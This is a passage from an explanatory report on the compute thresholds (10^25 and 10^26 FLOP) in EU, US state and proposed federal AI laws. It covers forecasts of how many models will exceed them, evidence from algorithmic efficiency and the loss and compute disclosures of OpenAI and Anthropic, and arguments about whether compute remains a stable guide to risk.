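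According to the bill's findings, AI innovation should remain accessible to academic researchers and start-ups as well as large companies, and the cost condition served that aim. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the condition raised the effective threshold for a training run to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and that figure would have risen as compute became cheaper. At the same prices, the condition did not raise the fine-tuning threshold, because 3 × 10^25 operations would already have cost enough to meet it, at about $21 million.

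SB 1047 would have required much more than the US order did. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required a yearly outside audit from 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". That objection applies to any size threshold, not just 10^26. California nevertheless kept the 10^26 threshold when it legislated a year later, though it reduced the duties.

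In between, in January 2025, the Biden administration used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls. The framework placed requirements on "controlled models" above that threshold. Kumar and Manning describe its aim as keeping the US and its allies in the lead in AI. This purpose differs from safety reporting, since a model can be worth keeping from a rival country even if it is unlikely to cause a disaster. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025.

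### The number becomes state law

California enacted SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. Its opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call for legislation that tracks the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They partly answer Newsom's objection by deferring it, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may be needed then.

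The findings explain why California wanted to single out frontier models, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules. Agreement with other governments is a practical reason to keep a number, because developers then have one calculation to make instead of several, but it isn't evidence that the number is in the right place.

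Any developer that trains or starts to train a model above the threshold must publish basic information about each such model it releases. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments for models they use internally.

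By the time SB 53 passed, three known models exceeded 10^26, according to Epoch AI's estimates: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The American threshold was now in roughly the same position as the EU's in 2023, with a few leading models above it and the rest below. CSIS concludes that, in practice, the threshold and revenue test would cover only xAI and OpenAI. But other developers may be covered because of models they have not released, since the law applies as soon as training starts.

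New York's RAISE Act eventually adopted the same threshold. According to CSIS, an earlier version paired 10^26 with a training cost of $100 million, as SB 1047 had. It also added a category for models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) if their compute cost at least $5 million. This was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in January 2025 with a reported cost of $6 million. The final version drops the distillation category and follows California. CSIS suggests that legislators saw the flaw in naming one technique, since a developer might find another way to make a small model powerful.

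A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, uses spending thresholds instead of a FLOP threshold. It would cover developers that have spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the past year. CSIS sees this as another attempt to cover models like R1, whose low reported cost excluded the many experiments that went into developing it. Massachusetts is considering a bill with California's threshold and revenue test.

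Illinois approved SB 315 in the summer of 2026. It closely resembles the California law but requires developers to use outside evaluators, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three states' laws as enacted.

### A federal bill with the same threshold

In July 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a bill to replace these state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when releasing it. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also need a safety framework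 and a yearly audit. Companies in the top tier, which starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, would need continuing checks by a licensed outside body.

The supporters' stated reasons concern the spending tests. A statement in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says tying coverage to large investments lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. The bill says the compute threshold should cover models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. But officials could only raise the threshold, even if more efficient algorithms made smaller models dangerous.

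One clause of the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties in this area, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If Congress passes it as written, the stopgap from the 2023 order will become the national definition of a frontier model.

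## Why does a fixed threshold cover more models every year?

Developers have been able to exceed the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for the longest time, so it shows most clearly how a fixed threshold covers more models each year. In 2020, developers trained only two models with more compute than that, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, they released over 40. By May 2025, when Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) came out, at least 324 models had probably exceeded it.

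The higher thresholds are also covering more models each year. Chips do more calculation per dollar each year, so a training run of a given size costs less, and AI developers have more money to spend.

### Cheaper chips

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much computing performance as in early 2023. To get this figure, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The best-fitting trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GB300, the chip on which buyers spent the most in late 2025, gives nearly three times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did two years earlier.

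This lowers the cost of reaching a legal threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost $7 million. Prices had hardly moved in the preceding months, so that is also a fair figure for late 2023, when the EU chose that threshold. At 49% growth a year, a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much after three years (1.49^3), so the same run would now cost about $2.1 million. The table applies this calculation to each of the main thresholds.

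| Training compute | Main use in law | Chip rental, late 2023 | Chip rental, late 2026, on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU general-purpose models | $70,000 | $21,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU models with systemic risk | $7 million | $2.1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Frontier models in US state laws | $70 million | $21 million |

The figures for 2026 are rough. Across the confidence interval, a 10^25 run would cost between $1.5 million and $2.8 million. The price data stop at the end of 2025 and cover purchased chips, whereas rental prices also depend on how scarce chips are. The European Commission started from a higher figure, tens of millions of euros, but a cost of €30 million would have fallen in the same proportion, to about €9 million.

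Many more companies can afford a training run of that size than could in 2023, and so can some universities, though a good model has costs beyond chip rental.

### Larger budgets

Higher spending has contributed more than cheaper chips to the growth in compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the rate at which chips have improved. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth to spending, and some to longer training runs and better hardware.

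Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost $7 million in 2023, or about six days of that spending. In late 2026 it would cost $2.1 million, or about half an hour of spending. Only part of the money goes on training, but a company with such a budget can cross the EU threshold with a minor model, or even an experiment.

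The leading developers also hold only a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Many of the other chips run services unrelated to training language models, but some of their owners could train a model above 10^25 FLOP.

### How fast the frontier moves away

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at the size of the largest training run of the day, and that the largest run then grows by a factor of g every year. After t years, the largest run is g^t times the threshold. The threshold is therefore 100 times below the frontier when g^t = 100, or:

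t = ln 100 / ln g

This takes about 3.3 years at fourfold growth and 2.9 years at fivefold growth. These rates match the range in an older Epoch AI analysis, whose fivefold figure for language models has a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

The EU threshold was already only a fifth of the estimated compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, so the frontier had to grow only 20-fold to reach 100 times the threshold. On trend, that would have happened between late 2025 and early 2026. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about 19 months after Gemini Ultra, and took ten times as much compute, which is growth of about 4.3 times a year. No one has published figures showing that this pace has continued since.

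There are reasons to expect slower growth. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the capacity of the largest data centre has grown by about 3.3 times a year. Training runs can outgrow both for a while by lasting longer, using a larger share of the chips or spreading over several sites, but not indefinitely. If growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, a threshold set at the frontier would take five years instead of three to fall 100 times below it, which is still short compared with the decades that many laws stay in force.

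The number of models above a fixed threshold rises because developers train few models near the frontier and many below it. Epoch AI measured each model's compute as a fraction of the largest run so far and found that this pattern had stayed fairly consistent since 2010. A threshold set at the frontier covers hardly any models at first. As the frontier moves up, the threshold becomes a smaller fraction of the largest run, and more developers reach it. In Epoch AI's median projection, 10^26 FLOP is the frontier in 2025 but only average in 2030, among models important enough for its database.

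### Forecasts for 2028 and beyond

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning used these trends to forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, then divided the total among models of different sizes. Because each step is uncertain, they gave ranges as well as medians. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year, but a threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number.

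The forecast also suggests that the difference between the EU and US thresholds will matter less. In Kumar and Manning's counts for early 2025, models above 10^25 outnumbered those above 10^26 by 15 to one. In their median forecasts for 2028, the ratio is two to one. By then a typical new model from a well-funded developer would exceed both thresholds.

Epoch AI published its own projection a month later. It starts with the largest training run, whose size depends on investment, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then distributes the expected number of notable models below that maximum, following the historical pattern. The projection counts a base model and the versions built on it as one model, as with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. It also leaves out models that are not notable, which changes the count little near the frontier but a lot at smaller sizes.

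The table compares both forecasts with counts of existing models. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and Epoch AI's run from its "conservative" scenario to its "aggressive" one.

| Source | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| CSIS, count from Epoch AI's data | May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2026 | | 10 |
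| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2027 | | 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2028 | | 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 about a year before Kumar and Manning's does, a small difference given how wide the ranges are. Even in the conservative scenario, 61 models pass 10^26 by 2030, because developers behind the leaders keep catching up. That scenario assumes that investment stops growing once companies have finished the data centres already under construction, and that only three models a year come within a tenth of the largest run. The aggressive scenario is harder to believe, because training alone would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, as much as the highest estimate Epoch AI found for all AI uses worldwide.

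Raising the threshold once would not help for long. In the median projection, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear only a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 exist by 2030.

### The forecasts so far

So far, the forecasts for 10^26 look too high. Epoch AI's median forecast implied about ten models above that threshold by the start of 2026. In May 2026, CSIS found only three, all of which had passed it by September 2025. Reaching even the conservative figure of ten by the start of 2027 would require seven more in about seven months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI calculated that at fourfold annual growth the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024, but the first to do so, Grok 3, came out in February 2025.

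Epoch AI's method did better when tested on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. Predictions this accurate are useful when dozens of models exceed a threshold, but an error of five is large when only three do.

One possible reason for the shortfall is that developers now publish fewer details of their training, and the count leaves out models whose compute nobody can estimate. Another is that developers have made fewer very large runs than the trend implied. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports the second explanation, at least for one leading company.

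The counts are also uncertain. In its list of 33 models above 10^25, Epoch AI rates nine estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure; Epoch AI infers that these models are above the threshold from how well they perform and how many chips their developers own. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it.

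Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute was known, then used the curve to estimate the compute of other models. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so an error of average size could mean that either one is actually below the EU threshold.

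The method also overestimates compute when a developer has found ways to get better results from the same amount, because its model then scores like a larger one. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores for this reason. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and this bias may be part of the reason.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the assumed number of chips and switched to a number format in which each chip does about half as many operations per second. Together these changes lower the estimate to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the US threshold. Nesov still thinks that Anthropic's largest models exceeded it.

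Errors of this size affect the count above 10^26 much more than the count above 10^25. Five of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are Anthropic's. If all five estimates were twice the true figure, only Claude 3 Opus would drop below 10^25, leaving 32 models above it. But Claude Opus 4 would drop below 10^26, leaving one model there instead of two. CSIS later reported three models above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 is not among them, but GPT-4.5 is, although the 2025 list had put it at only 6.4 × 10^25. It is therefore fairly safe to say that dozens of models exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. The number above the US threshold of 10^26 is small and uncertain, and the forecast of 81 by the end of 2028 will come true only if that number starts growing much faster.

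### Is wider coverage a fault?

Covering 165 models is a fault in a rule meant for the leading developers. The EU's upper tier is meant for the most advanced models, and there cannot be 165 of those at once. Epoch AI's 2025 list already included Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It also included the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had replaced several times.

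Covering more models burdens both developers and regulators. Evaluations, incident reporting and protection against theft take a far larger share of the budget at a company that spent $2 million on chips than at one that spent $200 million. Contesting the EU's presumption also takes work, and the Commission has to read each case. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold will have to either expand its staff or change the threshold. The burden is lighter under the California and New York laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

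If the rule is meant to cover dangerous models, a growing count may be a sign that it is working. Kumar and Manning ask whether risk depends on the absolute amount of compute used to train a model or on the amount relative to the largest models of its time. If risk depends on the absolute amount, a dangerous model stays dangerous after a hundred others have caught up with it. More companies would then hold such a model, and some of them would guard it badly.

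The argument for relative compute is that society adapts. By the time a capability is common, researchers have had years to study it, and defenders often have better models. A company can use this year's best model to find and fix software flaws that an older one could exploit. One more model also adds little danger if people can already download several like it. This argument applies well to many cyberattacks but less well to biological weapons, because better AI does not by itself give a hospital more beds or a vaccine.

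The question of which view is right for models just above 10^25 FLOP is partly empirical, and the evaluations that the threshold triggers should help settle it. If dozens of these evaluations reveal nothing dangerous, the Commission will have a good reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler likewise recommend that regulators update thresholds as the technology and the market change, and use other measures alongside them.

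Those evaluations will not stay valid for long, though, because better algorithms are changing what models just above the threshold can do. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) projects that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If computation per dollar grows 49% a year, cheaper chips would account for only about a sevenfold fall over that time. Most of the rest would have to come from training methods that need fewer FLOP, and a model that used them could match today's frontier models and still be below the threshold.

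## Why does the same threshold miss more and more capable models?

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU's upper threshold. Ten months later DeepSeek released an update of DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that threshold. The EU therefore presumes systemic risk only for GPT-4o, although the DeepSeek model is more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4o scores 128 and the DeepSeek model 136.5, and their margins of error do not overlap.

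### More capability from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes progress in it as a fall in the compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data.

In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla scores 111 on Epoch AI's index and Gopher 104. The mixture-of-experts design used in DeepSeek-V3 also improved efficiency. A dense model with the same 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. It would probably have been somewhat more capable too, so the true efficiency gain is less than 18-fold.

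Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to reach today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

The requirement has fallen tenfold when r^t = 10, which gives:

t = ln 10 / ln r

The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 25 months if r is 3, and in about 15 months if r is 6. The American threshold is ten times the European one. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would therefore have needed less than the EU's 10^25 by November 2025 at the slower rate, or by February 2025 at the faster one.

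Measuring r requires estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model, because usually nobody has trained that larger old-style model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company might do this, using made-up numbers. The company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or a little over threefold. The company could instead test its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

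The two answers differ because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, the mixture-of-experts design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25 FLOP. In that case, no single value of r applies to the whole field.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of about 5.3-fold to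 1.8-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. A study of prices estimated about threefold, using only open models, where competition affects prices less, and removing the effect of falling hardware costs. The three figures agree well, although one is a guess and another measures loss instead of useful abilities.

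Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from capabilities, and got about sixfold a year. The difficulty with benchmarks is that each covers a narrow range. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score close to zero on a test of research mathematics, and the best recent models all score close to full marks on an easy one. The paper therefore places models and benchmarks on one scale, using this formula:

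score = σ(α(C − D))

In this formula, C is the model's capability (not its compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The paper fixes the scale by setting D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a common-sense test. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on this test is 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

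The formula includes neither dates nor compute, so the trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Capability at the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Calculating the gain in efficiency from this rise also requires working out how much of it extra compute would have produced with unchanged methods.

Converting a capability gain into an equivalent increase in compute magnifies errors, because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If better methods contributed 20% less or more to the yearly capability gain than estimated, the sixfold estimate would become 4.2-fold or 8.6-fold. The inputs are also uncertain, because training compute is often an estimate and a single number cannot fully describe a model's capability. Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicts, and worse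 on one that uses images. Some scores also come from models that reason for a long time before they answer, which uses compute that training totals leave out.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It draws a best-fit line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least compute for their capability when they came out, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The 11.5-fold difference between GPT-4o and the DeepSeek update over ten months is within that range, at about 19-fold a year.

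Unlike the historical estimate, this one includes gains from training stages after pretraining and follows the developers who catch up most cheaply, some of whom train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. The higher figures are therefore more useful to a regulator who wants to know when the first small developer will reach a dangerous capability. The lower ones are a better guide to progress in pretraining methods.

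The table applies each rate to a capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in late 2023.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Source | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute required in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Historical estimate, 2012–2023 | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
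| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

The compute figure in the bottom row cannot be right. It equals two and a half weeks of work for a single A100 chip, and nobody can build a model better than the original GPT-4 with that little compute. The fastest rates probably describe a short period of rapid catching up, and scale-dependent methods lose much of their advantage in small training runs. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the capability requires well under 10^25 FLOP.

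### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the results for the released models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The uncertainty range for that speed-up is roughly four to ten times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures.

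Scaling laws would suggest the opposite. In a typical one, loss is L = E + A/C^a, where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and a are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the gap between L and E, so each drop in loss is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall faster, compute or efficiency has to grow much faster than before.

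Better methods are not the only possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. gw says the company then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used its spare chips for a quick series of larger runs. On this account, the steep line reflects a backlog as well as bigger training runs, and is weak evidence of how fast efficiency will improve from now on. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

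OpenAI's figures give gw some support. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3, a later and far more capable model, had 0.902. The loss changed so little in the earlier period that almost any return to normal progress would look like a large acceleration.

Anthropic's loss figures, which the company published in reply, show a smaller change. They were measured on different text, so only the rates of change are comparable. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to an unreleased model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. The comparison uses only the end points of each period, so it is cruder than METR's, but it suggests that much of the sevenfold figure is specific to OpenAI.

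Capabilities did not suddenly start to improve seven times as fast either. Epoch AI finds that its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, nearly two years before the break in OpenAI's loss. It links that change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, summarises an explanation that METR proposed on 5 December for the mismatch between loss and capabilities. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas on a benchmark the model can usually write out its reasoning first. A large improvement in predicting single tokens may therefore bring only a modest improvement on benchmarks. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less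 thoroughly than its usual reports.

The loss figures are good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026. They can't show how much of the improvement came from efficiency, because working that out also requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic gave some information about compute on 4 December 2026 in Kaplan's article, which was mainly about whether pretraining loss could serve as a basis for limits on AI development, and in a post on X by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect. McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most of those released in 2026 were below 10^26 FLOP, many of them far below it. McCandlish then clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, as backslashN reports.

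Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it accounts for most of the growth in capabilities, which makes total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer that put no limit on the pace of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP for any single model. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, but the developer would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

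Public estimates allow a rough check of whether "dominate" is fair. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year across the industry. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency would account for about two-fifths of the combined growth if it improved threefold a year, and slightly over half if it improved sixfold. So "dominate" is accurate for the industry as a whole only if the higher estimate is right.

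The case is stronger for the Anthropic models below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A 2026 model below the threshold used at most about six times as much, while two years of growth at the industry's pace would have meant 16 to 25 times as much. Over part of that period, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index rose from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 179.4 for Fable 5.2. If the estimate for Claude 3 Opus is too high, as McCandlish's statement suggests it may be, compute could have grown more than sixfold.

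Anthropic did not publish a total for each model or say which ones were below the threshold, so "most" could leave out its largest models. Vladimir Nesov points out in the LessWrong discussion that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov suggests Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, as the models below the threshold. If so, Anthropic's best models of late 2026 would still be above it. Even then, a law aimed at the frontier would have missed important models, because a leading developer sold those Opus models as leading products.

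The company also did not explain how it counts compute when several models share a base. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with additional training. If so, its total compute depends on whether Anthropic includes the original training run.

Nesov's estimates also illustrate how a single round of improvements can lower the compute needed for a given level of capability to the threshold. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods Anthropic developed afterwards are three times as efficient. A developer with those methods could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, though a model as good as Fable 5.2 would still need more.

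Under California's law, Anthropic does not have to publish the required information about a model that advanced the frontier with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if another of its models makes the company a frontier developer. Anthropic itself has been asking for a lower threshold for large developers since June 2026.

### The largest developers benefit too

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the developers with the most compute will tend to discover new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains this through two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach any given level of capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including those with the most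 compute, can reach a higher level than before with the same budget.

For example, suppose one company trains with 10^27 FLOP and another with 10^25, and both adopt a method that is ten times as efficient. The smaller company can now match what used to take 10^26 FLOP, and the larger one what used to take 10^28, so the larger company still has a 100-fold advantage. If the method helps more at larger scales, the larger company gains more than tenfold and its advantage grows. CNAS similarly expects that rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier while the capabilities they develop spread rapidly.

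The evidence up to early 2025 mostly supports this reply. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. As long as that holds, a threshold near the top of the field will cover the models in which new dangers first appear. Regulators and researchers can then study those dangers and prepare defences while only a few companies can build such models.

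This does not help with the models that catch up. A smaller developer may reach the same dangerous capability two years later with a tenth of the compute, and its model may fall below the threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that such capabilities will spread, and advise governments to prepare for them to be widely available.

Some proposals for international agreements have the same weakness. backslashN discusses Plan A, which would have developers make their algorithmic advances public. According to backslashN, the plan presents this as safe because governments would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use the advances. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters are enough to train it, and they are easier to hide. Another participant concludes that a pause on AI development could not last as long as the plan assumes. Nesov replies that the length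 of the pause depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which could still be a lot.

Anthropic's disclosure raises a further problem for the reply, which assumes that the developer with the most compute will put it into the largest training runs. In the third quarter of 2026, by Josh You's figures, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, enough for more than 450 training runs at the threshold if 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $21 million. The company evidently could afford to exceed the threshold with every model and chose to spend most of the money on other things, including the experiments that produce better methods. Its wealth did keep it at the frontier, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would predict, but the total compute used to train a single model no longer indicates that wealth.

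### Is compute a stable guide to risk?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes a more fundamental criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that thresholds like those in the US order and the EU's AI Act are likely to fail. She also finds it striking that no model in use at the time met the US threshold, which she takes to mean that the rule was based on a belief about future models and did little about harms from existing ones.

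This view goes further than that of Heim and Koessler, who also consider compute a crude proxy but think regulators can keep it useful by updating the threshold and adding other measures. Updating works if the proxy becomes less accurate at a steady, known rate. If the rate is unpredictable, regulators will not know how far to move the threshold until capable models already fall below it.

Scores on Epoch AI's index show that the relationship between size and capability is unstable. Llama 3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024, scores 117. Falcon-180B, released seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters, scores 111. Their margins of error overlap, but the smaller model is no worse. Even models released less than a month apart can score similarly with very different amounts of training compute. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scores 137, about the same as DeepSeek's March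 update, but it used 19 times as much training compute by the lower of Epoch AI's estimates. By CSIS's count, GPT-4.5 is a frontier model under California's law, while the DeepSeek model used about a thirtieth of the compute needed to qualify.

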